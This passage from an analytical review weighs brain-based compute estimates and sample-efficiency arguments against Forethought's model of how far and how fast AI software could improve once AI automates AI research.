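Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks these differences make the comparison useless for forecasting. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy in very different ways. He argues that they must also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation sounds more sensible only because people know less about it.

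On this view, the computation needed for human-level AI depends on how well researchers understand intelligence. They might need far more than a brain uses if they understand little, or less if they understand a great deal. Nobody knows how the amount needed changes as understanding grows, so an estimate of the brain's computation isn't enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

Yudkowsky is confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations per second than a brain usefully does, so he isn't claiming that software will fall short of the brain. He is confident partly because a fast serial processor can imitate many slow parallel ones, but not the other way round. The brain also uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires, so he doubts that its software is even 1% efficient.

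Neither reason is as strong as he suggests. Cannell replies that modern chips get most of their speed from doing many things at once, and that a purely serial program would waste nearly all of a chip's 100 billion transistors. The brain's energy use is also weak evidence about its software, because neurons have to spend energy pumping ions whether the algorithm is good or bad.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's forecast in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He accepts that power consumption would make a poor anchor, but says he would take it seriously if AI got steadily better as it used more power, had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power, and nobody had a better measure. He thinks computation roughly meets those conditions. He also sees more reason to expect engineers to match evolution's efficiency with computation than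 with energy.

Karnofsky's other reply, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, is that the anchors were meant to give rough bounds. If one very expensive way of building human-level AI becomes affordable by some year, somebody can build it by then, either that way or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky answers that the expensive way might not work at all. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving soon after GPT-3's level.

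Language models have kept improving, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had occurred by 2026, though it credits him with being right that human-level AI would come sooner than Cotra's estimate of the 2050s. This record is good evidence that compute is a useful measure of AI progress. It is much weaker evidence about whether 10^24 FLOP is a meaningful target, because nobody has yet matched a person's whole range of skills with any amount of compute.

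The reply about bounds defends one part of the brain anchor argument, the claim that a program needing no more than 10^24 FLOP could exist. To make that claim, a forecaster only has to believe that this much computation is enough to imitate a brain as it learns, not that AI must use computation as a brain does. Yudkowsky's objection still holds against anyone who assumes that researchers will naturally reach the brain's efficiency, or who tries to predict when they will.

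### Whether learning from less data takes more computation

A June 2026 LessWrong post, to which Byrnes replied in the comments, argues that people shouldn't take human sample efficiency as a sign that equally efficient AI software can be found, as many do. The post surveys ways AI could learn from less data and finds that most, including world models, synthetic documents and larger networks, use more computation.

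StarCraft II shows how this exchange can work. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then, by the post's estimate, from 13,300 years of play against itself. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, or 2.4 × 10^11 for each second of its own play. By the usual estimate, a brain uses about 4,000 times as much each second. AlphaStar therefore played 58,000 times as much as someone who practised for 2,000 hours, but used only 14 times as much computation as that person's brain did while practising. If we count everything since birth, a 20-year-old player has used about six times as much computation as AlphaStar. The comparison isn't between equally skilled players, because AlphaStar reached the top league and most people who practise for 2,000 hours don't. Still, AlphaStar needed almost 5 OOMs more data than the person but only about 1 OOM more computation, or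 no more if we count the person's whole life.

The LessWrong post does describe an exception, in which Lee and colleagues saved both text and compute by using grid patterns before ordinary training. But the saving was at most 1.6-fold, and the post predicts that such gains will run out as researchers use up the easy ones, after which using less data will require more compute. It concludes that training human-level AI will probably take at least 1,000 times more compute than the best consumer GPU can supply.

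Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees the data gap as a sign that human-level AI is a long way off, because nobody knows how to close it. The author also rejects this view, arguing that the missing pieces, such as world models and learning that continues after training, are mostly familiar, and that a model can take over a job without learning it as quickly as a person would. Once a company has trained the model, each further copy costs only what it takes to run.

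### Human-level AI on one gaming GPU

In a 2025 essay that the post quotes, Byrnes makes the much bolder guess that human-level AI will need something like one consumer gaming GPU, "not just for inference, but even for training from scratch". In 2021 he thought training could plausibly cost less than $10 million, which bought about 10^24 FLOP at 2019 prices.

His reasons are clearest in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which is mainly about running a trained system. He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes at synapses and narrows it to between 10^13 and 10^14 per second. He allows 1 FLOP for each spike, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100, because dendrites may do little more than simple logic. He then divides the result by perhaps 100 to account for writing the algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons.

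An old games console gives an idea of how much that last step could save. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that tried to reproduce its circuits exactly could barely keep up with it on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is 1,000 times faster. In the 1990s, programs that copied the console just well enough to play its games ran on 25-megahertz PCs, so the exact copy needed a computer about 120 times as fast.

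A single GPU's memory matters as much as its speed. Byrnes argues that the brain's 10^14 synapses hold at most about 10^11 bits of incompressible learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, and the gaming GPU he has in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, has 24 gigabytes of memory. Cannell puts the brain's capacity at 10 terabytes, 800 times Byrnes's figure. On Cannell's estimate, one gaming GPU couldn't store what an adult knows.

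Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one such PC could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. The same numbers imply that training it would take between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP (10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s over a lifetime of 10^9 seconds), which a GPU doing 10^14 FLOP/s could finish in less than four months. OpenAI used about a million times as much to train GPT-6 Astra. With today's methods, 10^21 FLOP is enough to train a billion-parameter network on about 170 billion tokens, which would produce a weak language model.

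The weakest step is the factor of 100, which Byrnes says he states without justification. The console example shows that a direct program can need far less compute than a simulation, but people had the console's manual. The compute needed might fall a great deal for some parts of the brain and hardly at all for others. Without this factor, and at the upper end of his other figures, the total is 10^23 FLOP, which would take the same GPU about 30 years.

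Cannell doubts that a radically better design than the brain's exists, because evolution arrived at similar kinds of nervous system in several distant lineages and AI researchers have also ended up with neural networks. He thinks software can still improve by a few orders of magnitude, but that developers will need much of that improvement just to reach human-level AI. The upper end of his range for the training compute needed to reach that level was 10^26 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's training run was almost ten times larger, and the model still doesn't match people at everything, so even Cannell's sceptical estimate leaves some room for better software.

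### Where the two sides really differ

Byrnes's reply to the LessWrong post shifts the argument from data to computation. He does think that brains learn from much less data than AI does, in the sense that matters, but he says he expects training to take little compute mainly because of his estimate of how much computation the brain does.

The crux seems to be whether the brain learns with little compute as well as little data. The post is right that needing little data doesn't show that a learner needs little compute. If the brain does 10^13 FLOP/s, people become experts with little data and only 10^22 FLOP, so the brain already runs an algorithm that saves both. If it does 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, and people may be making up for having little data by using more computation. Both values lie within Carlsmith's range.

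The post's survey can't settle the matter either, because it covers methods that people have already thought of, and Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to be unlike them. But he has no algorithm to show, so for now his case depends on uncertain neuroscience.

Byrnes noticed that the ratio of training compute to running compute per second is much higher for AI models than for the brain. A brain trains for about 10^9 seconds at the same rate at which it later runs. DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have to generate text at the speed of human thought for 10^13 seconds, or over 300,000 years, to use as much compute as its training did. Extrapolating from language models to larger systems, Byrnes found a gap of about 7 orders of magnitude between the two ratios and had no good explanation for it. For V4-Pro the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, of which three come from the brain's higher running compute and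 one from the model's higher training compute. So most of the gap, at least for today's models, is what we would expect if brains spend more computation on each moment of experience.

Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between the two sides:

- Better measurements of what neurons contribute to thinking and learning would narrow the estimate of B. A low figure would favour Byrnes.

- A new training method could cut data by 100-fold or more. The test would then be the total compute, including whatever went into synthetic text, imagined practice and helper models. If that fell as well, and kept falling at larger scales, Byrnes would look right. The ensembles and repeated passes that researchers have tried so far fail this test.

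- Somebody could try the driving experiment. The post's author gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of the game-playing agent EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. It would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer. Success would show that familiar methods can get by on human amounts of data if they have enough compute. Failure would be harder to read, since such a project could go wrong for many reasons.

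The answer matters for regulation. If the post is right, rules based on large training runs will keep working, though its author is less sure about running a trained model, which might fit on a consumer GPU. If Byrnes is right, people already have the necessary hardware at home. Nvidia had reportedly sold about 130,000 of the GPUs he had in mind by early 2023.

### Research without a human literature

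Even if efficient software is possible on chips, someone still has to find it. Forethought expects AI systems to do much of that work. In September 2026, Tom Davidson examined for Forethought whether a shortage of data could stop them.

Davidson starts from the point at which a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The AI systems would be faster, more numerous and better read than the researchers, but they would probably still need far more examples to learn something new. They would make up for this by using the human literature on current methods, but each important discovery would make that literature less useful. An AI researcher that had mastered the Transformer might invent a replacement for it, or a better programming language, and understand the invention less well than what it replaced. He compares this to general relativity,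 which physicists understand far better now than Einstein did in 1917.

He calls the extra work of learning a new method that has no literature a "paradigm tax". Companies can have AI produce millions of worked examples of the new method, or they can stay with methods their systems already know, but both slow progress.

The other obstacle is data quality. So far developers have improved it mostly by drawing on existing human skill. They filter out bad web pages, pay experts to record how they work, and turn existing software into exercises. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models to train its systems. None of this can produce examples better than the best human work. Beyond that level, AI has to make the examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the result, which uses scarce compute. If much of what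 researchers measure as software progress has come from better data, as Epoch AI suspects, forecasts that extend the trend are too optimistic.

Davidson still expects the two obstacles to slow progress rather than stop it. Developers already use reinforcement learning to go beyond human examples, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. AI companies can also study their own research, see where their systems do badly, and write training exercises for those weaknesses. He would be surprised if the obstacles together made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

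His main argument is that the obstacles make every step harder by about the same proportion. If every step in Forethought's accelerating toy example took 50% longer, the series would take twelve months instead of eight, but each step would still take three-quarters as long as the one before.

This depends on the tax staying level. If it grew by a third with each step, it would cancel the speed-up (3/4 × 4/3 = 1), and progress would stop accelerating. That could happen if each new method built on earlier AI inventions and so moved further from anything people had written about. Davidson expects the tax to fall instead, because companies will get better at teaching AI new ideas, and the tax will disappear once they can do it well. That may be right, but it assumes the improvement in learning that is in question.

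### Four routes to human sample efficiency

Davidson expects AI to learn from as little data as people do, or less, by the end of an intelligence explosion. He sees four ways to get there:

1. Better algorithms for training from scratch. The brain shows that human-level sample efficiency is possible, and AI has ways to improve on it. But he admits that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of language models has risen so far, and he isn't sure that this route will be enough.

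2. Better learning in context. Davidson thinks that to learn a whole job this way a model would have to store its own internal representations as it went along, instead of a list of words. He considers this likely to work, though it isn't how today's leading models learn.

3. Synthetic data, including practice in simulations. What counts here is how much real experience the system needs, but synthetic text often teaches less than human text does.

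4. A completely new approach, found by huge numbers of AI researchers searching in parallel.

A method that AI developed on coding and mathematics would also have to work on messier jobs. Davidson is fairly confident that it would, because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games. Human learning evolved for life as hunter-gatherers, yet it also works for string theory. This argument, one of his better ones, shows that a good learning algorithm would be widely useful once found, but not that anyone will find it.

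The LessWrong post points out that learning from less data can take more compute, a problem Davidson mostly passes over. He describes software progress as getting the same ability from less compute and less data, as if the two fell together. But synthetic data reduces the need for real data by using more compute, and long contexts and larger networks may do the same. In a software intelligence explosion the supply of chips hardly grows, so this extra compute would leave less for experiments. Sample efficiency could then rise to the human level while training compute stayed far above the brain's.

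Davidson thinks progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, because some advances help more at larger scales. He accepts that this "could very plausibly block" an intelligence explosion, but he counts it as a shortage of compute, so it doesn't change his conclusion about data.

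## How the anchor sets forecasts of total software gains

Forethought estimates that software could improve by 6 to 16 OOMs after a company first trains ASARA. This estimate adds 2 to 6 OOMs to reach the brain's learning efficiency and 4 to 10 OOMs beyond that.

In February 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated the total at 9 to 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of 13. The midpoint fell to 11 in August because they lowered the central estimate of the first distance from 5 OOMs to 4 and the upper estimate of the second from 12 to 10. In the February note, better software accounted for 13 of the 24 OOMs that AI could gain without collecting energy from space, better chips for about 6, and more chips for about 5.

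The total can be 6 or 16 only if both distances are at the same end of their ranges. If the distances were independent and every value in each range were equally likely, the total would have a 90% chance of being between 7.5 and 14.5. In Forethought's simulation, every total from 6 to 16 is equally likely instead, which gives more weight to the extremes.

### Turning OOMs into years

Effective compute for AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought counts each order of magnitude (OOM) as one year of AI progress and its forecast total of 6 to 16 OOMs as 6 to 16 years. That growth includes hardware, and Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, which would be a gain of about 3.2-fold a year. At that pace, human researchers would need 12 to 32 years to reach the forecast total. Three years of AI progress in one year, as Forethought describes it, therefore means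 making six years' worth of software progress in one year with no new chips.

The conversion between OOMs and years depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI's rough guess for software alone is tenfold a year, and training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Together they would make effective compute grow 50-fold a year, so 6 to 16 OOMs would take only 3.5 to 9.4 years. The simulation uses four doublings a year, or 16-fold, which puts its ceilings about 7 to 19 OOMs away rather than 6 to 16.

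Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, offers a guess at what each OOM would add once AI matches top experts. Each might bring three times as many copies, with each copy 1.25 times as fast and ranked 20 times higher in its profession. A 20-fold rise would take the 1,000th-best engineer to 50th. Six OOMs would take a company from 20,000 AI researchers working at 50 times human speed to 20 million working at 200 times human speed. They would also be far better than any person, though a scale based on human rankings becomes less meaningful beyond the top of the human range.

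### What the ceiling does inside the model

Forethought's model starts when a company deploys ASARA, and it keeps the supply of chips fixed. Before deployment, software doubles every three months, measured in copies run on the same chips or their equivalent.

Forethought estimates that ASARA would initially speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. This range comes from surveys of AI researchers, an analysis of ways AI could save time, and a simple economic model, not from a comparison with the brain. Most of these methods gave more than 8, but Forethought chose a cautious figure, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

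The pace of software progress then depends mainly on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. A hundred researchers working for two years provide twice the cumulative input of a hundred working for one year. Once AI does the research, better software also means more researchers. If r is 1, the extra researchers make up for the increasing difficulty of the work, and every doubling takes equally long. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

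The model calculates each doubling time from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1)).

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when a company doubles the number of researchers working in parallel. Its median is 0.3, because researchers duplicate one another's work and share the same chips for experiments. If r is 2.5, the exponent is −0.18, so software has to double five or six times before the pace of progress doubles.

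To keep software from becoming infinitely good in a finite time, Forethought makes r fall in a straight line as software improves, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r₀ is the starting value and x is the share of the distance that software has covered, measured in OOMs, then

r = r₀ × (1 − x).

Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1, at x = 1 − 1/r₀. Forethought's median for r₀ is 1.2, so acceleration ends after one-sixth of the distance to the ceiling, or 1.8 OOMs if the ceiling is 11 OOMs away. If r₀ is 3.6, the top of Forethought's range, acceleration ends after 72% of the distance, or 7.9 OOMs. In the median case, progress therefore starts slowing down before software has covered half of the 4 OOMs between ASARA and the brain.

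In that case, most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, and acceleration adds little. The acceleration lasts less than five months, and by the end a doubling takes only about a quarter less time than the first.

### When the ceiling matters

The table gives the years of AI progress that the model produces in its first year, for different starting values of r and ceilings. The initial speed-up and p are set to their medians, and the results are rounded to whole years.

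| r at the start | Ceiling 3 years away | 6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3.6 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 16 |

If r starts at 0.4, the ceiling makes no visible difference to total software gains, because progress slows long before software gets near it. But the ceiling almost entirely determines those gains if r starts at 3.6. In that case, with a ceiling 11 years away, software covers 95% of the distance in about three months.

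At the median of 1.2, moving the ceiling from 6 years away to 16 slows the fall in r, which adds only about two years of progress. The initial speed-up matters more. With the ceiling 11 years away, a speed-up of 2 gives about one year of progress in the first year, and a speed-up of 32 gives about seven.

This makes the uncertainty about the brain's computation less important than it appears. Carlsmith's range for that computation spans 4 OOMs, enough to move the total from 9 to 13 OOMs if everything else stays the same. In the median case, this changes the first year's progress by less than one year's worth of progress. The uncertainty matters much more if r is high.

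The straight-line fall in r is a guess, and Forethought warns that it "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might fall much faster if later improvements need huge experiments that nobody has the chips to run. Or they might stay high until software is within an OOM of the ceiling. If r stayed at 1.2 until then, software would make ten years of progress in a little over ten months, compared with about four years' worth in a year under the straight-line rule. Changing the path of r therefore affects the forecast more here than moving the ceiling by 5 OOMs.

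### How the ceiling affects the starting value of r

The distance to the ceiling also helps to determine where r starts. Forethought begins with Epoch AI's study of computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of research input. It then makes several adjustments:

- It doubles the figure to 2.8, because a company can use better training efficiency to build more capable models as well as to run more copies.
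- It raises this to 4 for improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompting and tools.
- It lowers this to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments will no longer be growing.
- It lowers this to 1.7 because researchers will no longer be able to look for easy improvements at each new scale of hardware.
- It lowers this to 1.2 because returns will get worse as software approaches the ceiling.

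The last step assumes that software is now about 10 OOMs from the ceiling and will gain 3 OOMs by 2030. Under the straight-line rule, r then falls by 30%, from 1.7 to 1.2. If the ceiling were only 6 OOMs away today, r would fall by half, to 0.85, so progress would slow from the day the company deployed ASARA.

Forethought isn't entirely consistent about this distance. In a version of the model that starts with today's AI, it puts the ceiling 14 OOMs away instead of 10. Using 14 in the last step would make the starting value of r about 1.3. That change is small compared with the simulation's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6. But a forecaster who moves the ceiling should also move the starting value of r, so the table understates how much the ceiling matters.

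### The results, and what happens when the ceiling moves

Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn at random from its ranges. The results were:

| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought says that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously, and its summary rounds the first column to 60% and 20%.

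After Lukas Finnveden questioned the upper limit of the range beyond the brain, Tom Davidson raised it from 10 OOMs to 16 and reran the model. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of at least ten years rose by about 10 percentage points. The chance of more than fifteen years of progress in four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

This pattern follows largely from where the ceilings are. The lowest ceiling in the original simulation allows six years of progress, so the ceiling never rules out three. In 40% of the runs, though, the ceiling allows less than ten years of progress, so those runs can't reach ten whatever the other values are. If the ceilings range from 6 to 22 years instead of 6 to 16, that share falls to 25%, and the share of runs where the ceiling allows more than fifteen years rises from 10% to 44%.

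The ceiling would matter more for the three-year result if it were much lower than Forethought thinks. If the brain were already close to the best possible learner, the total would be little more than the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match the brain, and a quarter of that range is below 3. Davidson's test raised only the top of the range, so it doesn't show how much the forecast depends on substantial room for improvement beyond the brain.

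The version that starts with today's AI gives a 59% chance of at least three years of progress in one year and a 32% chance of at least ten. It has a higher ceiling, 9 to 19 years away, but its r also starts at a median of 1.7, so either change could explain the increase in the chance of at least ten years.

In replies to readers of the Forethought report, Davidson gave two reasons to doubt that software would advance by ten years' worth of progress. He thought r could quite plausibly be below 1 already, and that even if it started above 1, there was a good chance it would fall below 1 at some point during 10 orders of magnitude of gains, especially if chips for experiments became scarce relative to researchers. Neither reason depends on software being close to the ceiling.

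### Forecasts made without the brain

Greenblatt's median forecast is 6 OOMs of progress in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. Redwood Research counts this as about five years of progress, at 1.2 OOMs a year, which is close to the four years that Forethought's model gives at its medians. Greenblatt based the forecast on an estimate of how much faster research would go, without using the brain or any other estimate of the ceiling.

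Greenblatt's forecast of 6 OOMs in a year can be right only if at least 6 OOMs are available. By Forethought's central estimate, the first 4 would bring software level with the brain, so the ceiling would have to be at least 2 OOMs above the brain. If returns fall steadily as software approaches the ceiling, the ceiling probably has to be much more than 6 OOMs away for software to gain 6 in a year. Someone who thinks the brain is near the limit of efficient learning should expect smaller gains than Greenblatt does, unless ASARA turns out to be much more than 4 OOMs behind the brain.

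The AI 2027 scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, forecasts faster progress. Its forecast comes mostly from estimating how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone without AI's help, then dividing by how much AI would speed them up. Forethought translates the median forecast into roughly six years of progress in eight months, or ten years in thirteen months, and gives about a 20% chance that progress will be faster. The translation is very rough because the scenario measures progress by what AI can do rather than in OOMs.

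The same group's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, also doesn't use the brain as an anchor. It estimates how much compute human-level AI requires by extending the trend in the length of programming tasks AI can complete, which the group considers better evidence than comparisons with the brain. In the model, once AI has automated coding, progress depends heavily on AI's "research taste", meaning how well it chooses and interprets experiments.

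With Lifland's median settings, improvements in taste alone would not make progress accelerate, since each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. The model includes a limit on intelligence, but its developers say this usually has little effect on how long AI takes to become superintelligent. The model forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities, not how many OOMs software will gain, so its results can't be compared directly with a total of 6 to 16 OOMs. But here, too, the returns to research affect the forecast more than the ceiling does. The model also allows the supply of chips to grow, so AI can keep improving after software progress slows.

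Research outside AI companies could also add to the feedback. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another, in an economy that can spend its extra output on more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity, or growth to infinity in a finite time, within six years. A model that reaches infinity can't have a binding ceiling, so this result is about whether growth would accelerate, not how far software could improve.

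### Running short of experiments

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett give the lowest forecast. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI research needs both thinking and experiments, and that more of one can't fully replace the other. With a fixed supply of chips, a company could have millions of AI researchers waiting for experiment results.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, adding researchers brings gains only up to a limit. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for workers and equipment in American manufacturing. They calculate that if the same figure applied to AI research, a software explosion would stop after less than one OOM.

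Suppose that research initially depends equally on labour and on chips for experiments. In the standard formula, an elasticity of 0.7 means that even an infinite number of researchers would raise total research input only about fivefold. Forethought's model uses an elasticity of exactly 1, which removes this cap. A 900-fold increase in labour then raises research input 30-fold.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, it makes almost no difference whether the ceiling is 6 OOMs away or 16. But a factory is weak evidence about an AI company. AI researchers can choose smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and think harder about the results, while a factory worker can't do much without a machine. Erdil and Barnett accept that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research and that it could be 1 or more. Among the kinds of software they studied, AI had the fastest growth in computing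 power for experiments and the fastest gains in efficiency. This fits the view that experiments matter a lot, but it doesn't show how well extra thinking could replace them.

### The time each round takes

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies another limit that could slow software progress before it reaches the ceiling. AI improves in rounds, as each system helps to build the next. For growth to reach infinity in a finite time, the rounds would have to shorten without limit, but training, testing and experiments probably have some minimum duration. For example, if each round took at least two months and improved software tenfold, software could gain at most 6 OOMs in a year, however far away the ceiling was.

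Forethought tested a version of its model in which the time needed to train new systems has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. Some software improvements then go towards shorter training runs instead of greater ability. The results hardly changed. The chance of at least ten years of progress in one year was 19%, compared with 17% in the matching version without this rule. But the rule lets training runs become as short as the pace of progress requires, so it doesn't test the effect of a minimum duration.

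A particular explosion may also stop below the ceiling Forethought tries to estimate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from the limits of a type of hardware, a type of algorithm or the available training data. The best possible neural network might be far less efficient than the best possible learner of any kind. Progress could then stop at the limit of neural networks, with most of the 6 to 16 OOMs remaining, until someone found a different approach.

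Early measurements of r would therefore be little help in predicting where progress will stop, though changes in r would be more informative. Under Forethought's straight-line rule, an r of 1.5 would fall to 1.25 after the first OOM if the ceiling were 6 OOMs away, and to 1.41 if it were 16 OOMs away. Researchers would need fairly precise measurements of r to distinguish these cases, but Forethought's current range for r is 0.4 to 3.6.
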